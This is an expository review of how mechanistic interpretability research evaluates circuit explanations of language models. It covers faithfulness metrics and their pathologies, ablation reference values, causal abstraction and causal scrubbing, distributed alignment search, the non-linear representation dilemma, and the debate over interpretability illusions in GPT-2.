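Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The ratio of averages is 3.5/4.1, or 85%. The individual ratios are 75% and 500%, which average about 288%. The second prompt dominates that average, even though the circuit is off by only 0.4, because the model's logit difference there is so small. On the indirect object circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the individual ratios, and a few prompts had ratios in the tens of thousands of per cent.

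*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) favours the ratio of averages. Current search algorithms add up a connection's importance across prompts, so a measure that also adds before dividing better matches what they search for. The paper also attributes the extreme ratios on undecided prompts to the metric itself, not to a major defect in the circuit.

However, averaging first lets errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit that overshoots by 2 on half the prompts and undershoots by 2 on the other half scores 100%. This matters for the indirect object circuit, whose scores varied widely from prompt to prompt even without the extreme cases. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a good average and low variance, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case too. Using differences in logits, without dividing, would show this variation without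 inflating scores on prompts where the two answers' logits are nearly equal.

### Scores below 0 and above 1

Many researchers subtract a baseline so that 0 means "no better than having no circuit" and 1 means "as good as the model":

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(∅) is the score with everything ablated. Faithfulness can fall below 0 or above 1, even though the formula looks like a percentage. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports 817 faithfulness scores for circuits found on one variant of a task and tested on the same variant or another. Of these, 125 are outside the 0 to 1 range, the lowest at −0.85 and the highest at 2.49. The paper attributes this to the denominator, which is close to zero whenever the intact model scores about the same as the fully ablated one.

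A circuit can also overshoot the full model's score because it leaves out components that oppose the answer. Suppose that, relative to a baseline of 0, some parts of a model add 5 to the score and others subtract 4, for a total of 1. A circuit that keeps all the positive parts but only enough of the negative ones to subtract 1.5 scores 3.5. Its faithfulness is therefore 3.5 divided by 1, or 3.5. The circuit includes everything that promotes the answer but still gives a badly distorted picture of the model.

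Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, reported a real case of this size. They studied garden path sentences, which lead the reader to expect one structure but have another. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" starts a new clause. They looked for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70m that affect which continuation the model prefers. Their circuit for these sentences had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. A second circuit, for sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20.

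Hanna and Mueller think the first circuit probably lacks many features that favour the garden path reading, so its score above 1 should not be read as a success. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved slowly towards 1, though not steadily. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features, which was too many to label by hand. They therefore analysed only the most influential features and did not claim to have the full mechanism.

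### When the reference value decides the result

The problem also occurs in models larger than GPT-2 small. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examines how Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, learns arbitrary labels from examples in its prompt. Each example is a short sentence followed by a made-up label such as "foo" or "bar", and the model must label a new sentence. According to the paper, some heads store the category of each example sentence at its label, others ("readers") look up the labels that match the new sentence, and a third group ("brakes") counteracts a bias towards the most recent label.

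Andrew Gao and William Gao tested 67 named heads by replacing the outputs of all other heads at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. They first replaced the outputs with their averages over ordinary text. On prompts with rare words as labels, the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79 with the 67 heads kept, to −0.83 with a random set of the same size, and to −0.82 with none kept. The circuit appeared to preserve nothing because the replacements were so unlike the heads' usual outputs on these prompts that the later layers could not work normally, whichever heads were kept.

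Gao and Gao then switched to activations from matched prompts, which had the same kind of task and the same pair of labels. By then they had added 12 heads they had missed. With resampled activations, the 79 heads lost 0.47 of an intact margin of 1.14, while a random set of heads lost 0.98. Most of the circuit's apparent failure had come from the reference value, and they could not have known this without the random set.

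Even matched replacements were hard to get right. The data file stored each prompt in several consecutive rows with different labels, and the first version of the resampling test took its replacements from the next row. In one set of prompts, the next row held the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the replacements pushed towards the wrong answer. In another, it held the same sentences with a different pair of made-up labels in the same arrangement, so the replacements could only help. Because the bug could push scores either way, it was hard to spot from the scores alone. After the correction, the result for Qwen3-4B on symbol labels such as "foo" and "bar" changed from 0.49 above the intact model to 0.28 below it, and the results for two other models rose.

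They later added another 110 heads. The resulting 189-head circuit beats the intact model by 0.89 on symbol labels and 1.26 on rare words, and they describe it as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. Under the 2022 definition of faithfulness, though, exceeding the model's performance counts against a circuit just as falling short does. The 79-head circuit is closer to the model on both kinds of label, because many of the heads still missing from the larger circuit lower performance. The test also covers only the final position, and everything before it runs normally. The result therefore supports the account of how the model reads the stored labels, while the account of how it stores them rests on other experiments.

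Gao and Gao do not claim that their circuit is minimal. Removing any single head from the intact Qwen3-4B lowers the margin by at most 0.14. No head can directly add more than about 0.2 to the margin, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 needs contributions from at least seven heads. Gao and Gao did not run the easier 2022 test, which allows the researcher to remove other heads first. Instead, they describe populations of heads and compare removing a whole population with removing random heads from the same layers. For a behaviour spread across so many heads, this is more informative than a list of heads that each pass a very low threshold.

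### Proposed repairs

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed to stop choosing the reference value by convention. A replacement can do damage in two ways: it removes the information that a component carried, and it may also feed misleading information to later layers. Only the first kind of damage says anything about the component's importance. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm:

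a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a

Replacing a single component with this value cannot give a higher loss than replacing it with zero or the average, because the search could have chosen either constant. This addresses the failure in Gao and Gao's first test, where the replacements disrupted the model so badly that it no longer mattered which heads remained.

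Optimal ablation replaces an arbitrary choice of constant with a principled one, but it suits only one of several questions a researcher might ask about a circuit. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry the information that the answer to a particular prompt is "Mary" and not "John", and it can't replace the part of the circuit that makes that choice. It can supply anything that all the prompts share, including the fact that the answer is a name. A researcher who wants her explanation to cover how the model determines that the answer is a name would do better to use zeros. The best constant also depends on the prompts and the loss, so she should fit it on one set of prompts and score the circuit on another.

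Even with a better reference value, an average can hide bad failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model, using KL divergence and resampled activations. They tested the indirect object circuit, the Python documentation circuit, and a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete ranges of years. The first two failed to match the full model even on ordinary inputs from the tasks they were meant to explain. KL divergence is not divided by the model's score, so these failures cannot come from the small denominators that produce ratios of tens of thousands of per cent.

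The worst case still depends on the ablation. A resampled activation may come from an input that happens to conflict badly with the one being tested, so the divergence partly reflects an unlucky pairing. The worst-case divergence also tends to grow with the number of inputs searched, so worst-case figures are comparable only between searches of similar size. Someone who wants to rely on a circuit in a safety-critical setting therefore has reason to examine the failures individually rather than go back to the average.

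Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed hypothesis tests to replace the informal judgement that a score is "high enough". The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The synthetic circuits, which people had built into the model by hand, met the idealised criteria. This is encouraging for the tests, since those circuits are known to be correct. The circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees.

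The meaning of a passing score depends on the comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beats all 100. That rules out luck, but the test is easy to pass because a random set of so few connections will rarely form a working path from input to output. A test that instead assumes the circuit and model perform alike may miss a real difference if the sample is small. Both kinds of test also take the choice of ablation as given. Gao and Gao's random sets were useful for a different purpose, exposing a test that could no longer distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

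The last repair is to bound the score. Wu and Barez (2026) proposed an alternative to the normalised score that stays between 0 and 1, and Barez and colleagues suggest a similar bound for scores that measure how well a reconstruction preserves a model's performance. A bound stops a few undecided prompts from dominating an average and makes scores easier to compare. But simply cutting off values above 1 would turn Hanna and Mueller's 3.48 into a perfect score and hide the missing features. A bounded score that falls when the circuit is either too weak or too strong would avoid this problem, but it would not show which of the two had happened.

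## What would show that a network carries out a particular algorithm?

A faithfulness score does not show which steps a circuit carries out. To test a claim about those steps, a researcher needs a prediction that follows from the proposed algorithm but not from its rivals. Researchers usually get one by changing an intermediate quantity in the computation and working out what the proposed algorithm would then output.

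### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out this approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), drawing on earlier work about when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues offered the theory as a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability. They describe the field's aim as finding algorithms that people can understand and that faithfully simplify the network.

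Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. The researcher thinks that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. She tests this in four steps:

1. She writes the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. The rules here are S = a + b and output = S + c. Intervening on a variable means fixing its value and leaving the other rules alone, so if she sets S to 9, the output is 9 + c whatever a and b are.
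2. She maps the algorithm's variables to activations in the network. For example, she proposes that a certain group of neurons in the middle layer holds S.
3. She performs an interchange intervention, which needs a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 9 on the source. Putting this value into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, she copies the activations of the chosen neurons from the source run into the base run. If she is right, the network's output changes from 6 to 12.
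4. She repeats this for many pairs of inputs and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps

The part of step 3 done on the network is ordinary activation patching. Here, though, the output must match the algorithm's precise prediction, not just move in the right direction.

A single swap is still weak evidence. If the neurons held b + c instead, the swap would put 11 into a run where a is 1, and the output would again be 12. If they held a + c, the output would be 10 + 2, which is also 12. Using (3, 6, 8) as the source separates the three hypotheses, because the output would be 12 if the neurons hold a + b, 15 for b + c and 13 for a + c. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless the input pairs distinguish it from plausible alternatives.

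The accuracy score is also a weaker test than the theory behind it requires. In a true causal abstraction, the researcher gets the same values for the algorithm's variables whether she intervenes on the network and translates the resulting state into those variables, or translates the intervention and performs it on the algorithm. This has to hold for every variable, including the intermediate ones. To check it, she would need to know which pattern of activations means "S is 9". She can swap activations without knowing this, but then she can compare only the outputs.

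In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik and co-authors point out that an accuracy of 100% does not guarantee a causal abstraction when the algorithm has several intermediate variables. In the addition example, the researcher could add a variable T = a × b to the algorithm, connect it to nothing else, and assign it to neurons that don't affect the output. Swapping T's value then changes neither the network's output nor the algorithm's, so accuracy stays at 100% even though the network never multiplies.

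Early versions of the method swapped only one variable at a time, so more false explanations passed. Erik and co-authors imagine a network with five copies of a check for whether a number is between 5 and 10. The network answers by majority vote, so changing one copy never changes the answer. They then construct a false explanation in which two parts check only the lower limit, two check only the upper limit and one checks both. They combine the parts so that swapping any one of them doesn't change the explanation's answer either. The explanation therefore passes every test that swaps one part at a time, and a researcher has to swap several at once to refute it.

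### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a related test in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher again pairs the network with a simpler algorithm but intervenes only on the network. She replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if her hypothesis is correct, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

When the addition network receives the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3. According to the hypothesis, the middle neurons affect the output only through S, so the researcher can replace their activations with those from any other input where a + b = 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and the output should still be 6. She can also replace the activation of any component that the hypothesis leaves out with that component's activation on a random input.

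The full procedure works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as it can. The output depends on S and c, so the procedure takes c from one input, say (7, 7, 3), and S from another, say (0, 3, 8). S depends on a and b, so it takes a = 0 and b = 3 from two further inputs. By the end, the network is using values from many inputs, and it should still output 6. If the neurons for S also carried something that later layers use, such as the value of a, these replacements would scramble it and performance would drop.

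Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They claimed that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. The third checks that no bracket closes before one has opened, which rules out strings like "())(". They also made more detailed claims about where these heads get their information, such as that an earlier head computes the overall proportion of opening brackets.

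The broad claims recovered 88–93% of the loss, which is a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. Recovering 100% means doing as well as the intact network. The final, more detailed hypothesis recovered 72%, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22. This is worse than ignoring the string and always giving a 26% chance of "balanced", the proportion of strings that were balanced, which would give a loss of about 0.57. The researchers still thought the explanation meaningful. Resampling leaves the network as confident as before, so each mistake carries a heavy penalty, and they expected that adjusting its confidence would greatly improve the loss. This seems reasonable, but it means that the percentage of loss recovered doesn't measure how much of the network's ability to recognise balanced strings the hypothesis explains.

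They also studied the induction heads in a two-layer language model without MLPs, using scrubbing to improve a hypothesis as well as to test it. A researcher can start with a vague hypothesis that preserves the model's performance, make it more specific, and measure how much each new claim lowers performance. This gave them a more refined account of the heads than the simple one they started with. But a score used to guide the search is no longer an independent test of the result, so researchers need to check the final hypothesis on text they didn't use in the search.

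Redwood Research acknowledges that the test is "not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses". It checks that the network treats two inputs alike whenever the algorithm does, which is a weaker claim than saying that an activation represents a particular variable.

### Which mistakes each method misses

A vague hypothesis is hard to refute with causal scrubbing because it permits few replacements. Erik and co-authors give an extreme example, an "explanation" that assigns a variable to every component and has each variable store everything it receives. This treats all the information in every component as relevant, so the researcher may not replace anything. The network runs unchanged and the explanation gets a perfect score, although it gives no information about how the network works.

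Causal scrubbing also compares the network's average result before the replacements with its average result after them, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they can with faithfulness scores. Interchange intervention accuracy avoids this by comparing outputs one swap at a time.

Erik had earlier proposed a different test, called a locally consistent abstraction, which compares the network and the algorithm one step at a time. The researcher translates the inputs to a step into the algorithm's variables, performs the step in both, and checks that the results agree. This requires her to find the translation, but it lets her look at the middle of the computation as well as the output. The methods disagree about several kinds of flawed explanation:

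| Flaw in the explanation | Interchange intervention accuracy | Causal scrubbing | Step-by-step comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| It includes an invented mechanism that never affects the output | Can pass | Can pass | Fails |
| It stores everything and claims that everything matters | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Its errors cancel on average | Fails | Can pass | Fails |
| It mentions only one of two identical circuits whose results the network averages | Fails | Fails | Often passes |

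Small errors can also matter less when an explanation is compared with the network step by step than when only the final outputs are compared. Erik and co-authors imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and an explanation that describes the same calculation with slightly less precise numbers. Every step is almost exactly right, but the rounding errors grow until the two simulations have nothing in common, so the explanation fails any test based on the final output.

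Requiring an explanation to pass every test can be impractical. Causal scrubbing can take a lot of computation, because the number of separate paths through the algorithm can grow exponentially with its size. Erik also doubts that the strictest test is always the best. As with backup heads, whether an explanation must mention a second copy of a circuit may depend on what the researcher wants to use the explanation for.

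### Learning the map

All these methods require the researcher to propose which activations correspond to which variables. A wrong guess can lead the researcher to reject an algorithm that the network does carry out, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the early work. Guessing correctly is especially hard because a network may spread one variable over many neurons.

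Suppose one neuron in the addition network holds S + 2c and another holds 2S − c. The network gets its answer by multiplying the first by 3, adding the second and dividing by 5, which gives S + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 9 and 3. On the source input (4, 5, 6), they hold 21 and 12. Swapping the first neuron gives an output of 13.2, swapping the second gives 7.8, and swapping both gives 15. None of these is the predicted 12, so a researcher who swaps whole neurons would wrongly reject the algorithm.

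The network keeps S separate from c along a diagonal direction that involves both neurons. Changing S from 3 to 9 along this direction while leaving c at 3 sets both neurons to 15 and produces an output of 12.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. The method then rotates the layer's activations into a new set of coordinates, swaps the chosen coordinates between the base and source runs, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. If the output differs from the algorithm's prediction, the method adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs without changing the network's weights. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training.

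Distributed alignment search (DAS) lets a researcher test an algorithm without guessing where the network represents its variables. But the researcher trains the map between the variables and the network's activations to make the algorithm fit, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it would be with a map fixed in advance. A learned direction can also change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

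A rotation is a linear map, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Using one assumes that the network represents variables along straight lines or in flat subspaces, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption. A rotation may miss a variable that the network encodes in a more complicated way, so one might expect a more flexible map to give a better test.

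### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that flexibility can destroy the test. They prove that if the researcher may use any reversible map, she can match a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them in order. This is true of text and digital images.
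- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network choose that output without a tie.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable, though not always true. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second assumption if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail because some models cannot produce certain tokens, but this seems rare in practice.

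The last assumption makes the theorem narrower than the slogan "any network can be mapped to any algorithm". A network that adds can't be mapped to an algorithm that multiplies, because their outputs differ even without interventions. But under the theorem, the network can be mapped to every procedure that gives the right sums, including procedures it doesn't use.

The proof relies on a map that can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input from them and look up the value of any variable. Suppose the researcher swaps S from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3). This gives a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, so the map can be defined to translate it into any activations that ordinary runs don't use, including ones that make the network output 12. The network only has to be capable of outputting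 12, and it need not have computed a + b at any point.

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. Their first test used a small network that receives four vectors and decides whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". With rotations, algorithms that compute these equalities fitted the early layers much better than the third. This had looked like evidence about where the network keeps the information. With the flexible map, the same algorithms fitted almost perfectly at every layer. Even when the network had random, untrained weights, the accuracy exceeded 80%.

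The flexible map didn't always succeed. Sutter and colleagues tried one algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector, and the map's accuracy stayed around 50%. When they cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the map reached over 99% on those 1,000. They conclude that the right map probably exists but was too complicated for their reversible network to learn from the larger set.

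Sutter and colleagues also tested language models, using the indirect object task with four Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". Only the two larger models learned the task. Even so, with the flexible map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly, and it also fitted the two smaller trained models, though less accurately.

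These language model results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They suggest that the map itself learned the task. A network with random weights has no algorithm for finding the indirect object, so 100% accuracy on such a network can't be evidence that it has one.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they had chosen themselves. For this they used the training method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which reverses DAS by fixing the map and training the network until its responses to swaps match the algorithm's. The task combined three yes-or-no conditions, P, Q and R, and there are two ways to calculate the answer:

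(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ. In a network trained to use the first formula, a rotation gave that formula a perfect score at the trained layer and gave the second about 75%. In a network trained to use the second, the first got about 65%. The flexible map gave both formulas perfect or nearly perfect scores in both networks. This is probably the most worrying of the experiments for anyone who wants to identify an algorithm, because the networks solve the task and the rotation could tell the two formulas apart.

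### Replies to the dilemma

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model got better at the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps also identified the right formula in the networks with a known algorithm. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task itself.

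There is also evidence that networks don't encode everything in the simplest linear way. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. Linear maps may still handle these cases. A circle, for example, lies in a flat plane, which a rotation can isolate if the researcher allows the variable two dimensions. But other variables may have no such plane, and a researcher who allows only linear maps will then reject a correct algorithm.

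An alternative is to allow more flexible maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers who trained probes to read information from activations faced the same choice some years earlier, because a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of revealing that the network represents it. These researchers proposed limits on what a probe could memorise and ways to measure the trade-off between its accuracy and complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled on an answer.

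Another reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and the one in the proof amounts to an enormous lookup table. In the main language model experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still scored perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. This check is easy to run and catches the most absurd result, but the test inputs have to be more than new combinations of familiar words.

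Requiring the map to generalise doesn't make the test fully reliable. In the experiments with two formulas, Sutter and colleagues used random vectors as inputs and scored the maps on fresh swaps, yet the wrong formula still fitted almost perfectly. Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised names, but it may not expose one that has learned a general way to convert the network's intermediate values into those of a different algorithm.

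The remaining option is to make the claim conditional on an assumption about representation. The researcher then claims only that the network computes S if it represents S linearly in a certain layer. Sutter and colleagues come close to this position. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations and explicitly trading off accuracy against complexity elsewhere. A conditional claim is more modest but easier to check, because other researchers can look for independent evidence about how the network represents S. It does not by itself single out one algorithm, since several may fit under the same assumption.

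### Axioms for every step

The accuracy score leaves the researcher ignorant of what happens between her intervention and the output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, sets out conditions that apply to the intermediate steps too. It treats an explanation as a series of components that correspond to successive parts of the network, with translations between the network's activations and the explanation's values. A number ε sets how much error the researcher will tolerate. Three of the axioms, applied to the addition network, require the following:

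- **Prefix equivalence.** The researcher runs the explanation from the input up to some point and compares its value with the network's state there. After the first step, the explanation gives S = 3 on (1, 2, 3), so the network's activations should translate to 3.
- **Component equivalence.** She checks each step on its own. She translates the network's actual state into S and c, applies the explanation's rule S + c, and compares the result with the network's next state.
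- **Prefix replaceability.** She lets the explanation compute the early part, translates its result back into activations, and lets the network do the rest. The network should give the same output as before.

Component equivalence closely resembles Erik's step-by-step comparison, and the double pendulum shows why it isn't enough. Small errors in each component can compound, so an explanation can satisfy component equivalence but not prefix equivalence. Checking components separately is still useful because it identifies which step is wrong, whereas a failed prediction at the output could come from any step.

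Prefix replaceability also tests whether the network uses what the explanation describes. The test replaces the earlier part of the network with the explanation's value of S, translated back into activations. If the network still produces the correct output, that value contains the information the later layers need from the replaced part.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* criticises interchange intervention accuracy for failing to compare internal representations directly. The criticism applies to the unused variable T = a × b, which doesn't affect the accuracy score. Under the paper's axioms, the researcher would have to show that some activations translate to the product of a and b, and idle neurons that don't encode this product would fail. The paper also argues that the checks need little enough computation to be practical. Its explanations are sequences, whereas Geiger's causal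 models can branch, but it describes how to rewrite a branching calculation as a sequence.

The paper presents the axioms as necessary conditions that may not be sufficient in every case. One reason for caution is that they depend on the translations. If every input produces distinct activations, an unrestricted translation can look up the value of S or T even if the network never calculates it. Prefix replaceability makes this harder, but if an explanation carries all its inputs forward, the translation back into activations could use them to reconstruct the network's state. Researchers who use the axioms therefore have to say which translations they allow and why.

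## Can a wrong explanation pass the tests?

Allowing only linear maps rules out some false matches between a network and an algorithm, but a linear intervention can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a researcher can copy information along a single direction, get exactly the output her explanation predicts, and still be wrong about the model, because the intervention may have worked through a route the model does not normally use.

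### Activating a dormant pathway

Their toy network copies a number x from its input to its output using three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = h₃ + 2h₂

In a normal run, the number travels through h₃. Nothing uses h₁, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call h₂ dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher wants to find where the network stores x. She runs it on x = 1, so the units hold (1, 0, 1), and copies in values from a run on x = 5, where they hold (5, 0, 5). Copying h₁ leaves the output at 1 because the output doesn't depend on h₁. Copying h₂ replaces 0 with 0, so the output stays at 1 whether she copies h₂ alone or together with h₁.

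She then copies the state's position along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, in the plane of h₁ and h₂, from the second run into the first. This position is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second. Copying it moves the first run's state by 4/√2 along the diagonal, which adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The units now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

Copying h₃ would have given the same output, so outputs alone can't show whether h₃ or the diagonal carries x in a normal run. The diagonal worked because h₁ differs between the runs and h₂ can affect the output. Moving along it converted the difference in h₁, which nothing downstream uses, into a value h₂ never has in a normal run.

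Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from one name, mostly by its position, and the MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads. Although Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train a direction in its activations to carry the order of the names. They copied the activations' component along this direction between sentences that differ only in name order, to try to make the model give the wrong name, and measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

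| What they copied | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the running state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

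The disconnected part of the MLP direction corresponds to h₁. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the running state, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on anything later. Without this part of the learned direction, the patch lost most of its effect. Each direction in the running state can be read by at least one later component, so the test there removed the part that the three name movers can't read, and the patch still worked.

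Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. More tellingly, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the MLP could not have learned what that direction represents.

Makelov and colleagues also trained directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Again, copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, and the learned directions failed without their disconnected parts. This may explain a result about ROME, a method that edits one MLP's weights to make a model state a different fact. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in a range of middle layers, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent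 to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention also depends on a disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

They expect such directions to be common. Whenever one component passes information to another through the running state, an MLP between them is likely to have one direction that varies with that information and another that could change the output. A search that rewards changes in the output can combine the two.

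### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They did not dispute that such directions exist, but they objected to calling them illusions and argued that the diagnostic test would also reject directions that nobody considers illusory.

Wu and colleagues use h₃ in the toy network as their example. The output doesn't change if h₃ rises and h₂ falls by half as much, so part of the h₃ direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with this remainder, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. By this test, the h₃ direction looks like an illusion, even though it carries x.

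The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the failure worse. But the diagonal direction then passes too, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves the same line. The test therefore can't separate good from bad directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion for a different reason. It should be more informative in GPT-2, where later components can use 768 dimensions of the MLP's activations.

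Wu and colleagues also argue that the network can be described in more than one way. The diagonal (1, 1)/√2 contributes x to the output, the opposite diagonal (1, −1)/√2 contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x, so the network can be seen as calculating x − x + x. In this description, the diagonal carries x and the opposite diagonal cancels it. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the toy example are artificial, because rotating the coordinates could put the diagonal in the place of h₃. They think real models are different because attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, and mixing their activations to make the illusory direction look meaningful would give a more complicated explanation.

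In the rest of the reply, Wu and colleagues turn to the experiments. They argue that a patch that flips 4% of answers has failed to find anything, given that GPT-2 got 91.6% of the answers right. They point out that the logit difference can make a trivial change look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without flipping many answers by itself. This defence is reasonable for a model with backup heads and several name movers.

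The objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. The algorithm they were testing amounted to "return the other prompt's answer", and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions would fit it. This objection doesn't apply to the indirect object experiment, which used new sentences for testing.

Both groups found the order of the names in the running state, where Wu and colleagues' own direction flipped about 70% of answers, compared with 4% in the MLP. They still disagree about whether the MLP contains two signals that cancel or no meaningful signal. Both descriptions fit a normal run, and patching the whole MLP can't distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely because strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare, yet the argument for cancellation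 implies that they exist in almost every MLP between two communicating components. I find this a persuasive reason not to say that the MLP normally carries the order of the names. It doesn't settle whether the direction is useful for controlling the model.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) treats the illusion as a special case of a more general problem, which is that researchers often take a larger change in the output as evidence that they have located a variable more precisely. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate variables, the median score for DAS was two to three times the score for copying the whole state, even though the whole state contains everything that DAS copies.

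The excess effect comes from the parts of the state that the learned direction leaves out. If a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying the whole, exactly in a linear network and approximately in other networks when the changes are small. In the plane of h₁ and h₂, for example, copying along one diagonal raises the output by 4, copying along the other lowers it by 4, and copying both leaves it unchanged. Copying one part can have a larger effect than copying the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that the part represents the variable more cleanly.

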